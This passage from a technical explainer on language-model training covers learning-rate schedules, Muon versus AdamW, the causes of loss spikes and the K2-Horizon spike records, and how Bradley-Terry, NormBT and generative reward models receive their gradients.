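Decay lowers the learning rate later in the run, which reduces the jitter that minibatch sampling causes around a minimum. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter language model, compares three decay schedules on a 257-million-parameter model. The validation loss was 2.815 with cosine decay to zero, 2.817 with linear decay to zero, and 2.845 with cosine decay to 10% of the peak. The final learning rate mattered more than the shape of the decay. In the full-size run, however, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak. The team suspected that limited numerical precision was the cause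 and held the rate at 1% of the peak for the rest of pretraining.

Its successor, *K2-Horizon*, provides a complete current recipe. All six models use AdamW with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and clipping at length 1. The other settings vary, as these three models show:

| Setting | 0.9B | 32B | 375B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update | 8.4 million | 19.9 million | 33.6 million |
| Updates | 600,000 | 1,100,000 | 450,000 |
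| Peak learning rate | 0.0008 | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |
| Warmup updates | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Weight decay (λ) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.073 |
| After warmup | Cosine decay to 10% | Constant | Constant |

Small experiments guided these choices. The best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The largest model activates only part of its network at a time, using about 23 billion parameters per token. The team had planned batches of 67 million tokens for this model, but halved them after smaller batches gave a lower training loss in three pilot models. The evidence was mixed, since validation loss improved in only two of the three.

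For the 32B model, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ = 0.000009 per step. After about 111,000 steps, a tenth of the run, an update's contribution has shrunk to 37% of its original size. The team set weight decay by this timescale because it depends on the learning rate and run length as well as λ.

Five of the six models kept their peak learning rate until the end of pretraining. Instead of decaying it, the team averaged the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). For the 375B model, it averaged four checkpoints taken 1,500 steps apart. Averaging has an effect similar to decay because jitter in different directions partly cancels out. The next training stage lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak. In the 375B run, clipping affected only about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second.

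### How much Muon saves

Many large models now use Muon instead. Li and colleagues list Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among them. They also cite an earlier report, based on a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW. Other comparisons found smaller savings. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss.

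Poor tuning of AdamW explains part of the difference. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimisers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best matrix-based optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of optimisers could also change as the learning rate decayed, so comparisons made partway through a run can mislead.

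The advantage also depends on batch size, so it may persist in the largest models despite that trend. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results deteriorated, while models trained with Muon or with SOAP, which runs an Adam-like update in a rotated coordinate system, continued to learn efficiently from each token. Large batches let a company spread training over more processors, so an optimiser that works well with them can shorten a run even if it saves few tokens.

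*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a paired benchmark that separates data, time and tuning. The researchers trained two language models and two image classifiers with each optimiser, using the same five sets of starting weights for both. Before these runs, they tried 23 configurations of each optimiser on each task.

| What the comparison holds equal | Result |
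|---|---|
| Data | Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs, by 5–7% on average for language and 12–26% for images |
| Training time | Muon's loss, averaged over the run, was 20–22% lower for images, but AdamW's was 3–7% lower for language |
| Tuning, with one configuration picked at random | The expected loss was 13.7% above the best available for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW |

The time result reflects Muon's slow updates. The optimiser took 56–70% of training time with Muon, compared with 6–9% with AdamW. The tuning result also depends on which 23 configurations Akhtar and colleagues tried. The gap almost vanished when ten of them were available (0.67% against 0.09%).

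These models were tiny, with between 2.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and all the runs used a single graphics processor, which matters most for the time comparison. For a square weight matrix of width n, five Newton-Schulz rounds take about 30n³ operations per update, however many tokens are in the batch. The forward and backward passes take 6n² operations per token, so with B tokens in the batch, the ratio of orthogonalisation to the passes is 5n/B. For the larger language model in the benchmark, with a width of 384 and 4,096 tokens per update, orthogonalisation adds 47% to the arithmetic for such a matrix. At the width and batch size of the 375B K2-Horizon model, it would add less than 0.1%. Muon also needs whole matrices, which large systems usually split across many processors. Khona and colleagues therefore assign entire layers to each processor for the update.

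Muon's advantage per token therefore seems real, but it is probably less than twofold against a well-tuned AdamW. The benchmark's time result does not apply to frontier models.

### How a harmless drift becomes a failure

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but some runs never recover. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) studies failures that appear only after long, apparently healthy training. It traces these "time-bomb spikes" to an interaction between Adam and low-precision arithmetic in the model's output layer.

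The output layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of each row with the final hidden vector h gives that token's score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each row's gradient is h times the token's error signal, which is its probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the error signals add up to zero, and so do the gradients of all the rows.

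Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is correct, and h is the single number 1. The gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A plain gradient step raises the first weight and lowers the other two by the same total amount, so the average of the three stays the same. Momentum also leaves the average unchanged, because it combines gradients that each add up to zero. But Adam's first step moves the three weights by +η, −η and −η, which lowers their average by η/3. In a real model, v differs greatly between common and rare tokens, so the updates remain unbalanced. Over a long run, the average logit can drift far from zero.

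In exact arithmetic, this drift would not matter. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and softmax divides this factor out. The probabilities therefore stay the same, as do the gradients in every layer.

But computers round the logits. Most large training runs do their matrix multiplications in BF16, a 16-bit format with about eight binary digits of precision. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, which produce probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so both probabilities become 0.5. Softmax programs usually subtract the largest logit first to avoid overflow, but this can't restore the difference lost in rounding.

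To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the output layer alone. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered the best use of computation for that size. "BF16 mixed", the usual choice for large models, stores the weights in the 32-bit format FP32 and rounds them for each multiplication. "BF16 true" also stores the output layer's weights and Adam's averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate, with a dash where they report no runs:

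| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The strongest evidence is that all five FP32 runs stayed stable at a learning rate where every BF16 run failed, even though the FP32 logits grew too. In the failed runs, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose.

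There are several ways to prevent the failure:

- **FP32 output layer.** This removes most of the rounding error, but the multiplication is slower and the logits take up twice as much memory.
- **SGD with momentum for the output layer only.** This stops the drift at its source. It needs a high β of 0.99, partly because it lacks Adam's boost to the small gradients of rare tokens.
- **Z-loss.** This adds a small penalty to the loss, 0.0001 times the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The penalty keeps the logits from drifting far.
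- **Centring.** After each update, the program subtracts the average row from every row of the output layer.

The last three methods also prevented failures in BF16 mixed and BF16 true and kept the rounding error small. In BF16 true, though, SGD with momentum ended at a noticeably higher loss than z-loss or centring.

Chen and colleagues also saw time-bomb spikes in models with 404 million parameters, and tested remedies for shorter spikes in models with up to 1.4 billion. They used high learning rates to provoke failures, and the highest in the table is 125 times the peak rate of the smallest K2-Horizon model. They also used no weight decay in the time-bomb experiments, and weight decay delays such failures. The experiments therefore show how a run can fail, but not how often large runs fail this way.

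Shorter spikes behaved differently. In one of them, a model with 162 million parameters had a loss of 610 on the token that completes "Commandery" after "Command". When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. More spikes soon followed even after they skipped the offending batches and restored an earlier optimiser state, which suggests that the cause was not simply bad training data. Adding adjustable scale factors, which many current models already have, to the normalisation layers largely removed these spikes.

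### When Adam's second average falls behind

In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute temporary loss spikes to a delay in v, Adam's average of squared gradients. Their simplest example is the loss ½θ², whose curvature is always 1. As θ approaches zero, the gradient shrinks and so does v. Adam divides by √v̂, so its effective learning rate, η/√v̂, keeps rising. With β₁ = 0.9, the run becomes unstable when this rate passes 38, which is Adam's counterpart of gradient descent's 2/η limit.

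The gradient then starts to grow. This raises v and shortens the steps, but only after a delay. With β₂ = 0.99, v keeps falling by about 1% per step until the new squared gradients exceed the old average. In one run, instability began at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845, after the loss had spiked. Once v rose, the steps shortened and the loss fell again. When Bai and colleagues lowered β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the run showed small oscillations instead of a spike.

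A smaller β₂ makes old gradients fade from v faster. Without new gradients, v takes 693 steps to halve at β₂ = 0.999 but 14 steps at 0.95. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 reduced the spikes in a transformer with 10 million parameters and in one with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

Bai and colleagues also looked for a warning sign by measuring the curvature along the direction of the gradient, after correcting it for Adam's rescaling. In the 10-million-parameter model, this value stayed above 2/η for three consecutive steps at each of the seven spikes and at no other time. The measurement requires extra calculations with the Hessian, which they consider too demanding for models far above 200 million parameters. Their proof covers only the one-parameter loss, so for real networks only these experiments support the explanation.

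Adam's division by √v̂ is involved in both kinds of failure. In the output layer it treats tokens unequally, and in Bai and colleagues' account it reacts too late.

### Spikes in a 375-billion-parameter run

The K2-Horizon team trained its models with a β₂ of 0.95, the kind of low value that Bai and colleagues recommend, but the loss still spiked many times. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. After a bad spike, the team could roll training back to an earlier checkpoint.

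| Model | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded steps | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B | 154 | 222 | 40 |

The 7B model had far more trouble than the 32B model, so size alone does not explain these numbers. Most spikes were short. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of the spikes that remained in the final history lasted four steps or fewer. But in one discarded stretch, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

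The team suspects that keeping the learning rate constant allowed spikes to continue late into training. In the runs with a constant rate, 43–67% of spikes began in the first 40% of training, compared with 91% in the 0.9B model, whose rate decayed. The 375B model's next training stage, which mostly used lower rates, had only 12 spikes and three rollbacks.

The length of the gradient gave almost no advance warning of spikes. The team modelled the chance of a spike in the 375B run from the gradient's length before clipping, allowing for other recent spikes and restarts. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the length over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second, though this rise may have been the beginning of the spike itself. Rises between 11 and 100 steps beforehand did not measurably change the odds.

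The team therefore relied on detecting spikes quickly and saving checkpoints often, about every 250 steps. An automatic monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if the loss had stayed high for ten consecutive steps. Restarting from a recent checkpoint did not always work. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps of it. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point. Another spike followed near step 200,520, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. Since the run could pass the same steps when it started from an earlier checkpoint, the spikes were probably caused at least partly by the saved weights and optimiser averages, not just by the training data.

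## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

Engineers train a reward model with the same backward pass and optimisers as other networks, but its training data record only which of two responses a person preferred, not what score each should get. The loss therefore has to turn a preference between two responses into derivatives for a network that scores one response at a time.

### From a language model to a single score

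A transformer calculates a list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates these lists. To make a reward model, engineers remove the output layer, which produces the logits, and attach a linear head, which returns a single number:

r = w · h + b

The representation h is the last layer's list of numbers for the final token of the response. The head has a list of weights w of the same length, and w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the lists have 4,096 entries, the head has 4,097 parameters. The reward model's billions of other parameters come from the pretrained model, and training adjusts them too.

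The head reads the final token's representation because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text. Attention in these models lets the calculation at each token use earlier tokens but not later ones. Lambert describes reading the final token as the most common design, often with a special end-of-text token in that position. The text includes the prompt, so the same response can score well after one question and badly after another.

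### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual loss comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items by paired comparisons. Their model gives each item a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A network's score can be negative, so reward modelling uses exp(r) as the strength. If r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ that of the rejected one, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) gives

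P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = sigmoid(d)

where d = r₁ − r₂ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the loss for one pair is

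L = −log sigmoid(d) = log(1 + exp(−d))

Its derivative with respect to the gap is

∂L/∂d = −exp(−d)/(1 + exp(−d)) = −(1 − sigmoid(d))

The error, 1 − sigmoid(d), is the probability that the model gave to the response the person rejected. Since d = r₁ − r₂, the derivative of the loss is minus the error with respect to the preferred score and plus the error with respect to the rejected score. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so each pair pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force.

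### How the error reaches the layers

The program runs the same network on both responses and then carries out a backward pass for the pair. As in any linear layer, the derivative of a weight is the error signal times the weight's input. Adding the contributions of the two responses gives

∂L/∂w = −(1 − sigmoid(d))(h₁ − h₂)

∂L/∂b = 0

The derivative for the bias b is zero because b raises both scores equally.

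The signal passed back into the network is −(1 − sigmoid(d))w at the preferred response's representation and (1 − sigmoid(d))w at the rejected one's. A gradient step therefore tends to move the preferred representation along w and the rejected one against it. At the output of the last layer, only the final token receives this signal. But attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into the final one, so the backward pass also sends part of the signal to their activations, and further back it reaches every token of the response and the prompt. The derivative for each weight in these layers is a sum over all the tokens in both texts.

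For example, suppose the representations have two entries, with h₁ = (1, 0) for the preferred response and h₂ = (0, 1) for the rejected one, and the head is w = (0.2, 1.0) with no bias. The scores are 0.2 and 1.0, so the gap is −0.8 and the model ranks the rejected response higher. It gives the person's choice a probability of 0.31. The loss is 1.17 and the error is 0.69.

The gradient for the head is −0.69 × (1, −1) = (−0.69, 0.69). A step with a learning rate of 0.5 that changes only the head gives w = (0.545, 0.655). The scores become 0.545 and 0.655, and the gap shrinks to −0.11. Repeating the step puts the pair in the right order:

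| Step | Gap before | Probability of the person's choice | Loss | Error | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.12 |

In real training, the other layers change as well. At the first step, the gradient of the loss with respect to the preferred representation is −0.69 × (0.2, 1.0) = (−0.14, −0.69). Because both values are negative, gradient descent updates the layers below to increase both entries of the representation, mostly the second, which has the larger weight.

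### Scores before the final token

The loss uses only the score at the final token, so the scores the head would give at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this at Meta by comparing the scores halfway through each pair of responses. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, the preferred response had the higher score 50.4% of the time at the halfway point, no better than guessing, and 90.3% of the time at the end. Even with 32 billion parameters, halfway accuracy was only 60.1%.

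Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss: the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the squared difference between each score and the next. Both apply a stop-gradient to the later score, so they only move the earlier score towards the later one. Halfway accuracy rose to 88.9% in the 32-billion-parameter model, with final accuracy almost unchanged, but only to 57.6% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The scores also became easier to interpret. For example, when a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number. The intermediate scores estimate the eventual reward, as the value network does in RLHF, and Nikulkov found that a single model could serve as both reward model and value network.

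### Only differences count

Adding 100 to every score does not change the gaps between scores, so the loss stays the same. The two responses in a pair normally share a prompt, so the loss also stays the same if the model adds a different constant for each prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard for engineers to set a threshold above which a response is good enough. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the arbitrary constant by shifting all the scores so that their contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

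The scale of the gaps between scores matters because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities. If people choose one kind of response over another 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the preferred kind scores about 2.2 higher, because the sigmoid of 2.2 is about 0.9.

### Easy pairs and wrong labels

The error depends strongly on how well the model already ranks the pair:

| Gap | Error | Loss |
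|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 5.007 |

Once the preferred response in a pair scores 5 points higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient. This is useful because training then concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally.

Mislabelled pairs can have a lot of influence because the error is largest when the model's scores strongly contradict the label. Suppose the model scores the better response 5 points higher, but the annotator chose the other one by mistake. The recorded gap is −5 and the error is 0.993, which is 148 times the error for a correctly labelled pair with the same scores. The error never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of a single wrong label. If a tenth of the labels for similar pairs are wrong, the effects of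 the correct and incorrect labels balance at a gap of 2.2, so the model still ranks the pairs correctly but with less confidence.

That balance requires the model to learn what similar pairs have in common. A large network can instead memorise individual pairs, including the wrong ones. Lambert reports that engineers therefore usually train reward models for only one pass through the data. Rankings make memorisation easier, since a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs and each response appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these pairs individually into the dataset caused overfitting, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

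Two common variants of the loss change the error. Label smoothing treats each label as, say, 90% certain, which changes the error to 0.9 − sigmoid(d). This error is zero at a gap of about 2.2 and negative beyond it, so training narrows larger gaps. A margin loss uses −log sigmoid(d − m), where m is larger if annotators rated the responses further apart. If the ratings were 5 and 2, m could be 3, and the pair would still have an error of 0.5 at a gap of 3. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits.

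### Why distant pairs get larger updates

The error is only one factor in the size of an update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper at the ICML conference, show that the distance between the two representations matters too. For the head this follows exactly from the formula for ∂L/∂w, whose length is

‖∂L/∂w‖ = (1 − sigmoid(d)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

In the worked example, the distance ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is √2, or 1.41, and the gradient's length is 0.98. A closer pair, with representations (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), gets the same scores from the same head, 0.2 and 1.0, so its gap is also −0.8 and its error is also 0.69. But its distance is 0.8, so the gradient's length is only 0.55. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the closer pair's gap to −0.58 and the distant pair's gap to −0.11. The closer pair's gap changes less because the distance affects both how far the head moves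 and how much that movement changes the gap.

For the rest of the network, the result rests on an assumption. Let J₁ and J₂ be the Jacobians of the two representations with respect to the parameters below the head. The gradient for these parameters is −(1 − sigmoid(d))(J₁ − J₂)ᵀw. Xie and colleagues assume that similar representations have similar Jacobians, so that ‖J₁ − J₂‖ is at most a constant K times ‖h₁ − h₂‖. The length of the whole gradient is then at most

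(1 − sigmoid(d)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖ × √(1 + K²‖w‖²)

This is only an upper limit, so under the assumption a close pair must have a small gradient, but a distant pair may also have a small one. The assumption could also fail, since two texts could produce very different activations but nearly the same representation.

Measurements suggest that the relationship holds fairly well in practice. Xie and colleagues found that the gradient grew with the distance among pairs with nearly the same error. They also found a correlation of 0.93 between the distance and the length of the full gradient of r₁ − r₂ for a reward model built on Gemma 2B. For one built on Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later in training.

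The pairs with the smallest distances often require close reading. RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, has four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest gradients. In one Reasoning pair, two programs for finding the largest prime factor of n differ by a single letter. The correct program checks whether each divisor j is prime, while the faulty one checks whether n is prime. In a typical Safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the texts have little in common.

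The distance limits how far the error can be from 0.5, because the gap can be no larger than ‖w‖ times the distance. If a pair is very close, the gap is near zero and the error is near 0.5, whichever response the model ranks higher. The model therefore can't misrank such a pair badly, but the pair produces only small updates even though the model is almost undecided about it.

### NormBT and its results

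Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

μ/(‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε)

Here μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and ε prevents division by zero. Close pairs get a weight above 1 and distant pairs a weight below 1. Dividing by the full gradient length would be more precise, but it would require extra backward passes, while the distance is already available from the forward pass. NormBT also applies a stop-gradient to the pair's weight, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by moving the representations apart.

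If μ is set to the average distance of the two pairs above, 1.11, both head gradients have a length of 0.76. After one step, the gap is −0.26 for the distant pair and −0.49 for the close one. NormBT makes the head move equally far for both pairs, but the same movement still changes the distant pair's gap more.

Xie and colleagues trained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, Unified-Feedback and Skywork. They tuned the learning rate of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with a broad search. The table shows how many percentage points of RewardBench accuracy NormBT gained or lost against that baseline:

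| Model and dataset | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

Reasoning improved in all four settings. The other categories changed little on average, although the Llama model trained on Skywork lost accuracy in both Chat and Safety. Five repetitions on 40,000 pairs with different random seeds gave similar results. Reasoning rose by 5.2 points (standard error 2.1), while Safety fell by 0.2, less than its standard error of 0.5. The extra correct answers were concentrated among close pairs, as the theory predicts.

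Several alternatives did worse than the full method. These results are for Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback:

| Method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with label smoothing | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin inside the sigmoid | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with gradient clipping at 5 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity in place of distance | 75.4 | 71.9 |
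| NormBT with representations averaged over all tokens | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| NormBT without the running average | 65.0 | 67.8 |

The version with averaged representations fits the explanation, because the head doesn't take those averages as input and their distance is not part of its gradient. The failure without the running average probably happened because the typical distance changes a lot during training, so dividing by it alone changes the size of every update. Xie and colleagues trained with SGD and momentum, where this has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Simple clipping achieved about half of the Reasoning gain, although clipping at 3 instead of 5 did not help.

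Weighting close pairs more heavily is useful only if their labels are reliable. Some pairs are close because the responses are near-duplicates, and the annotator's choice between them may be almost random. Xie and colleagues used curated datasets without tied ratings, and they say that noisier data may need extra handling. They also tested the reward models by using them to select the best of up to 402 responses to a prompt. A larger reward model, used as the reference, gave NormBT's selections higher scores, but the experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

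### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from a few assumptions. Each response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is assumed to follow the same logistic distribution for every pair, and the sigmoid is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead would give a different formula, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

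Another difficulty is that reward models often have few comparisons per response. In a public arena where people compared 130 chatbots, each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its strength directly. In reward modelling, annotators often see each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate strengths takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model avoids this problem by calculating all the scores with the same parameters, so a comparison between two texts also affects the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network trained on fixed representations recovers the true differences in reward. In practice, training also changes the representations, which the proof does not cover.

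Other limits come from using a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several, including that the model has no outcome for a tie and compresses safety, accuracy and helpfulness into one number. The model also forces preferences to be transitive. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, both score gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If people instead prefer C to A as often as they prefer A to B and B to C, the best fit gives all three the same score.

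A single score also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The fitted gap is 0.41, the same as if every annotator slightly preferred short answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. A response that half the annotators love and half dislike can have high probabilities at both ends of the scale. The loss is the negative log probability that the preferred response has the higher rating, and its gradient passes through the probabilities of the rating tokens.

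Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to choose the best one. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and using its output as the score. In RLHF, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because they determine the reward variance.

### Other kinds of reward model

Some reward models learn from ratings or correctness labels instead of comparisons. The error signal then enters the network at different places:

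| Type | Output | Where the error signal enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One score per response | Final token of both responses |
| Multi-attribute | One score for each quality, such as correctness or verbosity | Final representation of a single response |
| Outcome | Probability at each token that the final answer will be right | Every token of the response |
| Process | Correctness of each reasoning step | End of each step |
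| Generative | A written judgement or verdict | Tokens of the judgement |

An outcome reward model learns from solutions that a person or program has marked right or wrong. Every token of a wrong solution gets the label "wrong", even in correct steps. A process reward model avoids this because its training data has a label for each step, but collecting those labels takes much more work.

A reward model can also learn from both comparisons and ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two heads to one network. One head learns from comparisons and the other predicts ratings of several attributes. The gradients from both heads add up in the shared layers, so training on ratings can improve the comparison head's score even when only that score is used. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a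 70-billion-parameter baseline.

### How generative reward models receive their gradient

A generative reward model keeps its ordinary output layer. It reads the prompt, usually with two responses, and writes a verdict such as A or B, often after writing an analysis.

If a reward model reads both responses and writes only a verdict, A or B, training works as in pretraining, with the correct verdict as the token to predict. If other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of A is sigmoid(a − b), where a and b are the logits of the two verdict tokens. The loss then has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the score difference d replaced by a − b when A is correct and b − a when B is correct. Because the model reads both responses together, a − b need not be the difference between two separate scores, so the model can represent circular preferences, such as X over Y, Y over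 Z, and Z over X. Its verdict can also depend on which response comes first, so engineers often train it on both orders.

Training is harder when the reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes the probability of a judgement as the probability of the critique times the probability of the verdict given that critique, and notes that the labels supervise only the verdict. The verdict's gradient can pass back through the activations at the critique's tokens, but not through the random sampling that selected those tokens. On its own, this gradient trains the model to reach a verdict from a critique, but not to write better critiques.

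Reinforcement learning can train the critique as well. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several judgements of the same pair and gives each a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes every token in a judgement more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six of eight judgements are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct judgement gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, the pair provides no training signal.

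This normalisation can cancel an intended bonus. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave correct judgements a bonus when the majority verdict was right in both orders of the responses. Within a group, the bonus either doubled every correct reward or left them all unchanged. If three-quarters of the judgements in a group are correct, rewards of 2 and 0 have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so each correct judgement gets +0.58 after normalisation, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. The bonus had essentially no effect on training.

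GRPO also rewards the whole text for its last word. A flawed analysis that reaches the right verdict gets the same credit as a sound one, and with only two verdicts even a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* criticises earlier work for assuming that correct verdicts would lead to sound critiques. Two other approaches provide more detailed signals:

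- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge to fill in a form with one entry for each criterion. The reward checks each entry against the median assessment of several frontier models, but still leaves the free-form reasoning unsupervised.
- *RM-OPD* (2026) first trains specialist judges for different domains. A single student then writes its own judgements, and the specialists provide a training signal at every token, including those of the analysis.

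Reinforcement learning can improve a judge's accuracy. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories, using a larger judge's verdicts as labels. The judge's accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after it learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

But the more accurate judges were often worse at training other models. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues used both kinds to train story-writing policies with an online version of DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy at its peak. However, the two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, and the reference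 model that rated the stories was also verdict-only, so it may have favoured judges like itself. A smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive.

### What developers use in 2026

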